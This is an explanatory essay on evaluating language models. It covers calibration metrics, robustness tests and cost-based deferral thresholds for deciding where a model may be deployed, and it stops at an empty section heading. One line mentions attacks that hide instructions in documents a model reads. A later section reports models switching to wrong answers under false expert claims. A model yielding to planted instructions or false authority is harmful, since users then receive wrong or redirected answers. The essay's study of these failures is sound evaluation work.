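# Using calibration and robustness together to decide where a language model may be deployed

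## What do accuracy, calibration and robustness measure?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Businesses and public bodies use these models to answer questions, sort documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks with software tools. Before putting a model to work, they usually test it on questions with known answers. The share it answers correctly is its accuracy. This figure doesn't show which answers to trust, and it may differ when real users type carelessly, phrase their questions differently or ask about other subjects.

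Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Robustness measures how well a model keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not affect the right answer.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, measured accuracy, calibration and robustness for 30 models. Their benchmark, HELM, used the same tasks for all three measures where possible, so that readers could see the trade-offs between them. Developers have mostly not adopted this practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

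### Accuracy, and three sources of confidence

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. It depends on the rule for marking answers right, and a bad rule can outweigh every other influence on the score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) used a marking program that looked for the answer letter at the start of a reply or of its last line. When they asked five small models to reason before answering, measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.10–0.20. Most of the fall disappeared when they changed only the marking program.

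Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 assigned to an answer. There are at least three ways to get this number from a language model, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups earlier research similarly.

- Token probabilities. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. Long answers get tiny products, so testers often take the geometric mean instead: an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71.
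- Stated confidence. The tester asks the model how sure it is and reads the number in the reply.
- Agreement between repeated answers. The tester puts the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the share of the most common answer. If 40 of 50 replies are "B", the confidence in "B" is 0.8.

These numbers can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability is the chance of one particular string following one particular stretch of text, so it drops when an answer has many good wordings. A stated confidence is generated text, and "95%" may be little more than a phrase the model learned to produce in training. Agreement measures how much the replies vary, so a question that misleads the model the same way every time produces complete agreement on a wrong answer. With four options, agreement also can't fall below a quarter, because the most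 common answer always gets at least that share of the replies.

Token confidence also depends heavily on the text around the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. On average, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence did after the bare question, but worse than token confidence did after the original prompt. Most of the change between the two settings came from the wording of the instruction.

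Studies disagree about which source of confidence is best. On a hard ten-option exam, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence for the same questions, and even further above accuracy. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found nearly the reverse. When 17 models predicted facts such as a person's income bracket from census records, the models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident in their token probabilities but much better calibrated when asked for a number. An exam question has one right answer, while a census record leaves income partly open, and this difference may explain some of the conflict. A model's reported confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the source and the prompt.

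### Three scores on ten answers

A model is calibrated if P(right | confidence = p) = p for every value p that it gives. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, not of a single answer. Testers use three scores to evaluate confidence. Each score requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for every answer, which is easy for exam questions and much harder for a free-form essay.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

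ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the groups. The best possible value is zero.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − z)²

Lower is better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

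AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table gives three made-up sets of confidences for those same ten answers.

| | Varied | Constant | Halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 right answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
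| 2 right answers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 1 wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 2 wrong answers | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.415 |
| Brier score | 0.091 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In the "varied" column, all five answers at 0.9 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. Two of the three answers at 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.067, and both answers at 0.3 are wrong, a gap of 0.3. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.13. The squared differences add up to 0.05 + 0.32 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.91, so the Brier score over the ten answers is 0.091. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95.

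The "constant" column has a perfect ECE because its confidence always equals the overall accuracy, which leaves no gap between the two in its single group. But it is useless for picking out errors, since no confidence cut-off can separate the three wrong answers from the seven right ones. Anyone can get a low ECE this way because, as Cruz and colleagues point out, a model that always outputs the average outcome is calibrated by definition.

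Halving the confidences instead more than triples ECE but leaves AUROC at 0.95, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. A user who read "0.45" as a 45% chance of being right would distrust five answers that are all correct.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, confidence 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and confidence 0.9 has 0.25. Because the score combines two properties in one number, a mediocre score doesn't show which of them is at fault.

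### Reading a reliability diagram, and why ECE is slippery

A reliability diagram plots the groups used to compute ECE, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model has its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The "varied" confidences give two points above the diagonal, (0.9, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.67), and one below it, (0.3, 0). ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point. The diagram is useful alongside ECE because it shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, and an error at confidence 0.95 usually matters more than one at 0.3.

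ECE depends on how one chooses to group the answers. If all ten "varied" answers are in one group, their mean confidence is 0.69 and their accuracy is 0.70. ECE drops from 0.13 to 0.01 because underconfidence in some of the original groups cancels overconfidence in others.

Fine groups cause the opposite problem by making measured calibration error too high. Suppose a model always gives confidence 0.7 and has a 70% chance of being right each time, so its true calibration error is zero. In a sample of ten answers, it gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. In every other sample, accuracy is above or below 0.7, and ECE counts either difference as miscalibration because it takes absolute values. Measured ECE therefore averages about 0.11. With 1,000 answers in the group it would average about 0.01, so the bias is worst when a small test set is divided into many groups.

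Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran this kind of experiment a million times. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier, drew 200 answers at a time, and used 15 groups of equal width. Measured ECE was consistently large. Using groups with equal numbers of answers reduced the bias. The standard estimate can also be too low in some conditions, as in the one-group example. In a further test on ten image models, choosing by standard ECE identified the best method for correcting confidences in only three cases, while choosing by a less biased variant did so in seven.

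Researchers have been trying to measure calibration error without groups. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to the confidences on one part of the data and measure how much error it removes on another part. On average, their estimate never exceeds the true calibration error. They also show that an unbiased estimate is impossible even in the simplest setting. Binned ECE is still commonly used, and a reader should look for the number of answers and the kind of groups next to any ECE figure. If the confidences come from token probabilities, the reader should also look for how these were rescaled, because Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their choice of rescaling for the answer letters' probabilities changed ECE by 0.149 on average.

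Comparing two models by ECE has a separate flaw, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive from the constant case. If a model gives every answer confidence q and has accuracy a, then

ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models give confidence 0.9 to every answer, but one has accuracy 0.6 and the other 0.8. Their ECEs are 0.3 and 0.1, and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated, though neither model's confidence shows which of its answers are wrong. One remedy from Yang and colleagues is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Under controls of this kind, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be the worse one. ECE is still a valid description of one model on one task, where a smaller gap between confidence and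 accuracy benefits the user whatever its cause. But it is a poor basis for concluding that one model has better judgement than another.

### Kinds of change that robustness can refer to

"Robust" has a less precise meaning than "calibrated". The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness to include accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness under almost any variation of input or context. It also criticizes studies for defining the term in ways that make comparison hard. When a study describes a model as robust, it helps to ask what changed in the input or context.

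- Paraphrase: the same request in other words, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Moving the instruction to another place in the prompt belongs here as well. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this with five small models on two tasks that involve sorting short texts, and accuracy fell in all ten combinations, by 0.061 to 0.471. On longer reasoning questions the same move made little difference.
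- Noise: typing errors, odd punctuation, and mistakes left by scanning or speech recognition.
- Changed tools or formats: a database that returns its fields in a new order, a different date format, a renamed parameter. This matters most for agents, which are models that act through other software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score such changes separately from outright tool faults, such as time-outs and error messages.
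- Distribution shift: a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it meets in use, for instance a new dialect or a new branch of medicine. Sometimes only the mix of inputs shifts. Sometimes the right answer to an old question changes too, as when a law is amended, and then an unchanged answer is a mistake.
- Deliberate attack: someone searches for an input that makes the model fail, or hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

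Paraphrase, noise and format changes are easy to test, because the tester starts from a question with a known answer and makes a perturbation, a deliberate change that leaves the answer the same. Testing for shift requires fresh data with known answers, and ideally some knowledge of what the model was trained on. Testing attacks requires many attempts, each adapted to how the model responded to the last. Liang and colleagues left shift and attacks out of HELM for those reasons, and Rabanser and colleagues leave out attacks. A published robustness score therefore often covers only mild, accidental changes, and a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform against a determined attacker or with an unfamiliar population of users.

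Some tests fall between these kinds. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, gave four small models health questions in two altered forms. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. Adding a false health claim, with a note that evidence did not support it, lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Neither change altered the right answer, but the false claim added misleading content, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

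### Keeping accuracy and keeping the answer

The usual robustness score is accuracy retained:

accuracy retained = accuracy on perturbed inputs / accuracy on original inputs

Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so a model gets no extra credit for doing better on the altered inputs. Other studies report the drop in percentage points, which can give a different impression. Drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.4 to 0.3 are both ten points, but the first model keeps 89% of its accuracy and the second keeps 75%.

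Measured robustness also depends on whether the tester averages over perturbations or takes the worst case, as Liang and colleagues did. Suppose the earlier model, which answered seven of ten questions correctly, gets a different one of those seven wrong under each of three rewordings. Its accuracy is 0.6 under every rewording, so it retains 86% of its original accuracy on average. It answers only four questions correctly under all three rewordings, so its worst-case accuracy is 0.4 and it retains 57%.

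Label agreement ignores the right answers and asks only whether the model's own answers stayed put:

label agreement = inputs with the same answer before and after the perturbation / all inputs

Some papers report the flip rate, which is 1 minus label agreement. A flip can turn a right answer wrong, a wrong answer right, or one wrong answer into another. All three lower label agreement, but accuracy changes only by the difference between the first two counts. If a rewording makes two of the model's seven right answers wrong and corrects two of its three wrong ones, accuracy retained is 1.0 and label agreement is 0.6. Accuracy can never fall by more than the flip rate, so high label agreement rules out a large loss of accuracy.

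This kind of cancellation occurs in real tests. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) examined models that locate items on a computer screen. Changing the visual style altered whether 698 of 4,680 predictions were correct. Of these, 378 became wrong and 320 became right, so the net effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who looked only at accuracy retained would conclude that style didn't affect the models, even though a redesign could break a user's working routine.

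In the health study, two models had almost the same flip rate under false claims, about 19.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-nano lost 8. Zhao and Yang attribute this to Qwen switching more often between wrong answers. Qwen would also have lost less accuracy if it had changed more wrong answers to correct ones. The gap is six questions out of 300, so the example is better evidence that similar flip rates can come with different accuracy losses than that the two models differ.

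Label agreement compares a model's answers to altered inputs, while agreement as a source of confidence compares its repeated answers to one unaltered input. A model can answer consistently when a question is repeated but change its answer when the input is altered. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. On average, 89% of its repeated answers to a question agreed. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, the model's most common choice kept the same content for only 56% of them, so part of its apparent certainty was a preference for certain positions on the list.

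Neither kind of agreement measures whether an answer is correct, so a model can be perfectly stable and wrong. Ding's main data came from 53 students, who drew 50 answers per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For 28% of the questions, every student who ran them got a confident wrong answer, even though each used their own prompt. A few of the answer keys look faulty, which inflates these figures somewhat. In a smaller check on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

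Asking a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both models can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14 of the same questions wrong, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option.

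## Why does a deployment decision need both properties and an accuracy floor?

Calibration and robustness describe how a model does over many answers. Its deployers, however, must decide whether to act on each answer or defer it, which means passing it to a person or a safer fallback. Deferring takes time, and acting on a wrong answer loses money or does worse harm. Calibration and robustness determine which of these losses the deployer bears, and accuracy limits how much the model can save at all. This is easiest to see with prices on errors and reviews.

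### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, R the cost of a review, and L the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Assume for now that reviewers correct every error they see. Acting on the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, while a review costs R whatever the answer turns out to be. So acting alone is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R / L

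The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. For 5 reviews it is 0.8, and for 1,000 it is 0.999. If an error costs no more than a review, nothing is worth reviewing.

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other documents. Later authors usually cite Chow's 1970 paper, which restates the rule and works out its consequences. One consequence is that the threshold determines how many extra reviews it takes to catch one more error. Raising the threshold slightly from 0.8 catches about one error for every 5 extra reviews. At 0.95 it takes 20 reviews to catch an error, and at 0.99 it takes 100. The best threshold is the one at which catching one more error is worth exactly the reviews it takes.

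The same comparison is also called the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to answers that may be faulty. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%.

The rule needs the true probability p, but a deployed system only has the model's confidence, so that confidence needs to be calibrated. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and reviews once the probabilities contain estimation errors. But calibration doesn't have to be perfect everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only uses which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 0.95, giving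 an answer a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.97 doesn't change the decision, but giving it 0.97 when it should have got 0.90 does.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the threshold into a marking scheme for tests of language models. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With t = 0.95 the penalty is 19, which matches the prices above. A right answer saves the 1 that a review would cost, while a wrong answer costs 20 but also saves that 1, for a net loss of 19. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and may score better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

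Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt and letting the model decide when to defer hasn't worked well so far. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers to hard questions even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for being right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, the abstention rate hardly changed with the stated penalty, but applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards improved the results. Exceptions include models trained for one particular penalty, which beat an external threshold when that penalty was high. For an off-the-shelf model, though, it seems safer to put the threshold in the surrounding software.

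### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests and its model answers 90% of them correctly. A review costs 1, an error costs 20, and the acceptance threshold is 0.95. Reviewing everything would cost 10,000, so using the model must cost less than that to be worthwhile.

A calibrated model might give confidence 0.97 to 8,000 of its answers and 0.62 to the other 2,000. The system acts on the 8,000 without review, so the 240 errors among them (3%) go undetected. Reviewers check the other 2,000 and fix the 760 errors they contain. At 20 per undetected error and 1 per review, the total cost is 240 × 20 + 2,000 = 6,800.

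An overconfident model with the same accuracy assigns every answer a confidence of 0.97. The system never defers, so all 1,000 errors go undetected and the cost is 20,000. That is twice the cost of reviewing every answer, so the company would do better to ignore the confidences and review everything. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point: two models that are right 90% of the time "are not interchangeable", because only one of them flags its errors.

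Now suppose customers phrase their requests differently, and accuracy falls to 80%. If the calibrated model's confidence falls too, more answers land below the threshold. The system then defers 4,000 answers and acts on 6,000, of which 180 are wrong, at a cost of 7,600. If the model's confidence stays the same, the system still acts on 8,000 answers, but 1,200 of them are wrong, and the cost is 26,000. The overconfident model costs 40,000 if the rewording also cuts its accuracy to 80%, and still costs 20,000 if the model is robust to the rewording.

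| Model | Requests | Accuracy | Acted on | Undetected errors | Reviews | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (people check everything) | any | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated | original, or reworded if robust | 90% | 8,000 | 240 | 2,000 | 6,800 |
| Calibrated, brittle, confidence falls | reworded | 80% | 6,000 | 180 | 4,000 | 7,600 |
| Calibrated, brittle, confidence does not react | reworded | 80% | 8,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 26,000 |
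| Overconfident | original, or reworded if robust | 90% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Overconfident, brittle | reworded | 80% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

If brittleness lowers the calibrated model's accuracy by ten percentage points and its confidence drops too, its total cost rises by 800 because more answers are sent for review. If its confidence doesn't drop, the total rises by 19,200 because the extra errors go through without review.

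Neither property is enough alone. With robustness but no calibration, the cost stays at 20,000 when the wording changes, which is worse than having no model. A model calibrated on the original wording costs 6,800 while the wording stays the same, but may cost 26,000 when it changes. The company can't use the confidences to distinguish these two cases, because they predict 8,000 × 0.03 = 240 undetected errors in both. If the confidence doesn't react to rewording, the average cost reaches that of reviewing everything once a sixth of the requests are reworded.

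Strictly speaking, the company needs calibration on the requests it actually gets. A model calibrated on those requests would save money even if it were brittle, as the 7,600 row shows. But testers usually measure calibration on one fixed set of questions. If rewording changes neither a model's accuracy nor its confidence, that measurement still applies to the reworded requests. Whether calibration and robustness tend to occur together in practice is a separate question.

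The calibrated model in the table saves 3,200 because it also has good discrimination. Calibration alone wouldn't save this money. A constant confidence of 0.90 would also be calibrated here, but the system would then defer all 10,000 answers.

The prices matter too, because a simple count of bad decisions can mislead. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Formalism and Approach for Improving Robustness of Large Language Models*, define a "composite risk" that counts both wrong answers and cases where the model declines to answer but would have been right. On the original requests, the calibrated model gives 240 wrong answers and withholds 1,240 right ones, for a total of 1,480 failures. The overconfident model has only 1,000 failures, so it looks better when all failures count equally, even though it costs almost three times as much.

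### The same pattern on a river

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured costs of this kind on real data, although with a conventional classifier instead of a language model. The classifier uses the weather and the flow of the Columbia River to predict whether the water is above 18°C on a given day, a temperature that can harm salmon. They counted a missed warm day as equal to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equal to 3. Because the two errors differ so much, each prediction needs its own confidence threshold. A prediction of "cool" needs a confidence of 0.99 before anyone should act on it, and a prediction of "warm" needs only 0.67.

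Reviewing every day would cost 1.0 per day. Chow's rule cost 0.416 per day and sent 31% of the days to review. When a deliberately overconfident model replaced the original, the cost of Chow's rule rose to 1.478, so here too overconfidence was worse than reviewing everything. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it cost more, at 0.567 per day. One likely reason is that the "cool" threshold requires distinguishing a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and the separate model had few errors to learn from.

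They then moved the classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule deferred only 8% to 36% of the cases there and was never the cheapest policy. Reviewing everything was cheapest at eight of the ten stations. This looks a lot like the 26,000 row of the table, where accuracy falls but confidence doesn't. The prices were illustrative, the reviewers were simulated, and a new river is a much bigger change than a new phrasing, so I would not expect effects of the same size in language models. But the study does show that the unreactive case can occur with a real classifier.

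### Reviewers make mistakes and run out of time

The worked example assumes perfect reviewers. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops this assumption for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If r is the chance that an answer is still wrong after a review, the threshold becomes

1 − r − R / L

Informative confidence is more valuable when reviewers make mistakes. If 2% of answers are still wrong after review, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The calibrated model's cost on the original requests rises from 6,800 to 7,600, and the cost of reviewing everything rises from 10,000 to 14,000. If 5% are still wrong after review, the threshold is 0.90, which is the model's accuracy. Reviewing everything then costs 20,000, the same as reviewing nothing, but the calibrated model costs only 8,800 because it sends reviewers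 the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

Deferring answers also only helps if the company has enough staff to review them. When the calibrated model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, the number of reviews doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. Suppose the company can review only 2,500 and releases a random 1,500 of the deferred answers unchecked. About 45% of those are wrong, and the total cost rises from 7,600 to about 19,750, nearly as much as the overconfident model's on its good days. Lonkar accounts for this by capping the share of cases that go to review. If no threshold satisfies both the cap and the limits on errors, the system doesn't qualify to act alone. Nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

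The confidence must also refer to the thing the system acts on. If an invoice has ten fields, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole invoice is right with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The invoice therefore falls below a threshold of 0.95 even though every field passes it.

### Why accuracy needs its own minimum

A program could answer "B" to every four-option question with confidence 0.25. If the right answers are spread evenly across the four letters, it is right 25% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. It is also perfectly robust, because rewording a question never changes the program's answer. But it is useless, because with the prices above, the company would defer every answer and pay 10,000 for reviews on top of paying for the program.

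Scores that evaluate confidence don't reliably identify this guesser. Its Brier score of 0.1875 is better than the 0.21 of the earlier model with 70% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.7, and both have an AUROC of 0.5. Of these measures, only accuracy shows that the earlier model is more useful. Deployers should therefore first set an accuracy floor, a minimum share of right answers on the intended task, and check calibration and robustness only for models that reach it.

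How high should the floor be? The cost of review gives part of the answer. Each answer that the system acts on saves a review and risks an error, so the saving per request, measured in reviews, is

coverage × (1 − error rate among accepted answers × L / R) − running cost

Coverage is the share of requests that the system handles without deferral. On the original requests, the calibrated model has a coverage of 0.8 and is wrong on 3% of the requests it handles. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the model saves 0.8 × (1 − 0.03 × 20) = 0.32 reviews per request before running costs. *DATUM* (2026), which presents a language-model system for spatial reasoning, similarly plots the cost of several systems as the cost of a missed problem rises from 1 review to 200, with "review everything" as a flat line. A system stops paying for itself where its cost crosses that line. In the worked example,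 this happens at 10 reviews per error for the overconfident model and about 33 for the calibrated model.

Suppose running the model costs as much as 0.2 reviews per request. If its confidence is the same for every answer, the company can only accept all the answers or none, and the model must be right 96% of the time to break even. If its confidence sorts answers as well as the calibrated model's does, with 3% errors among those accepted, the company only has to accept half of the answers to break even. In principle, the model's overall accuracy could then be just under 50%, because the rejected answers could all be wrong. The accuracy floor therefore depends on how informative the model's confidence is, as well as on the prices.

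A cautious buyer should lean towards the higher figure, since it is still sufficient if the model's confidence becomes unreliable. With 96% accuracy, acting on everything costs no more than reviewing everything, even with running costs included. With 90% accuracy, the company depends on the model's confidence to avoid the outcome in the 20,000 row. That may be reasonable, but it needs more evidence.

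Another way to set the floor is to use the accuracy of the simplest existing alternative. In the river study, the classifier was right on 92.7% of days, while a simple formula that used only the month was right on 94.1%, so this floor would have ruled out the classifier. Yu and colleagues deliberately left the calendar out of the classifier because they wanted to study deferral, not to make the best forecast.

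If people do the job now, their accuracy and the model's should be compared on the same cases, and if the system defers some cases to reviewers, the deferred cases should also be compared separately. Yu and colleagues show that deferring a group of cases raises overall accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on that group. Because misses were so serious, their error-predicting policy deferred many days that the classifier had classified correctly, and the classifier's accuracy on the deferred days was 93%. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. An average figure for human performance wouldn't have been enough to predict whether deferral would raise or lower accuracy.

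### Does a very accurate model need either property?

One could object that only mediocre models have this problem. If a model gets 99% of the 10,000 requests right, acting on every answer costs 2,000, far below the 6,800 for the calibrated model with 90% accuracy, and requires no confidence estimates. I think the objection is right about this comparison. A company that can choose between nine more points of accuracy and better confidence estimates should often take the accuracy, and this will be true of more tasks as models improve.

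But someone still needs to find the remaining 100 errors. Suppose the model's confidence is below the threshold for 300 answers, including 80 of the errors. Reviewing those 300 leaves 20 errors and brings the cost down to 300 + 20 × 20 = 700, about a third of what it was.

The cost of an error also matters more. At 99% accuracy, acting on everything is cheaper than reviewing everything only if an error costs less than 100 reviews. A wrong drug dose could easily cost more than that. If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, acting on everything costs as much as 100,000 reviews, ten times the cost of reviewing everything.

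A model with high accuracy per answer can also have low accuracy per task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and it can't recover from them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that calibration matters most in multi-step tasks, because each decision to act, check or ask for help affects what the agent sees next and whether it can still recover.

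Finally, the 99% accuracy was measured on test questions. Anyone who relies on it in deployment is assuming that the model is robust, so that its accuracy holds on real requests. If rewording cut accuracy to 95%, there would be 500 errors instead of 100, and acting on every answer would cost 10,000, which cancels the entire saving.

The objection holds only when no recognisable group of answers falls below the threshold under any conditions in which the model will be used. In that case, every review wastes money. But finding out whether a model is in that situation requires testing its calibration and robustness.

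## Do calibration and robustness go together?

If calibrated models were reliably robust, or robust models reliably calibrated, a deployer could measure one property and skip the other. The two properties may be linked across models, with the models that give the most stable answers also being the best calibrated. They may also be linked within a single model, with the model overconfident on the inputs where its answer changes easily. A link within a model would help a deployer decide which answers to review, but only a link across models would let them skip a test.

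### Image classifiers

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the single-model version on three image classifiers. The classifiers were right on 91.4% of test images in CIFAR-10, 79.2% in CIFAR-100 and 77.7% in ImageNet, all standard datasets. For each test image, Qin and colleagues searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the classifier predict another class. They ranked the images by the size of that change, split them into ten equal groups, and compared accuracy with mean confidence in each group.

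Accuracy and confidence were both lower for images whose predictions flipped easily. Confidence was always higher than accuracy, and the gap was generally largest for these images. ECE was close to zero for the images whose predictions were hardest to flip. The exception was ImageNet, the largest dataset, where the most easily flipped group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain this.

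A plausible reason for the pattern is that overconfident networks lower their confidence too little near the boundary between two classes. If a tiny change to an image flips the network's prediction, the image lies close to such a boundary, and the network should be unsure about it.

Qin and colleagues then used the ten groups to adapt label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence that trains a network towards a target such as 0.9 for the right class instead of 1. They gave each group its own target and adjusted it after each round of training, according to how overconfident the network was on separate images in the same group. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.025 to 0.006, compared with 0.012 when all images shared one adjustable target. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions, it fell from 0.167 to 0.064, compared with 0.096 for the shared target. Knowing which images flipped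 easily therefore helped to correct the network's confidence, especially under distribution shift.

These attacks made tiny changes to pixels. Text has no equivalent, because replacing even one word is a visible change, so claims about language models need separate evidence.

### Wrong answers give way more easily

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 language models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. It asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician who is confident that a particular wrong option is correct. GPT-5 gave the claimed option 4% of the time, GPT-4 80%, and the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B 94%.

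Their published counts can also show whether models switch to the claimed option more often when their first answer was wrong. The table shows how often six of the models did so, excluding questions on which the model had already chosen that option by itself.

| Model | Switched when first answer was right | Switched when first answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 9.1% |
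| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 36.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 92.5% | 93.0% |

All 22 models changed wrong answers more often than right ones after a false claim, although for Qwen 2.5 1.5B the difference is negligible. An answer that a model keeps after a false claim is therefore more likely to be right.

Switching is a fairly weak sign of an error, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its answer on 96 questions, and its first answer had been right on 73 of them. The first answer was wrong on 24% of the questions where the model switched, compared with 7% of those where it didn't. A company that reviewed every switched answer would catch 23 errors and miss 79. That would still be worth doing if an error cost as much as 20 reviews.

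Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform more where they are less certain. GPT-4 followed 43% of the false claims in elementary mathematics and 94% in international law. But its accuracy in international law was 85% without the false claims, so it seems to have known that subject fairly well.

### Using stability to correct confidence

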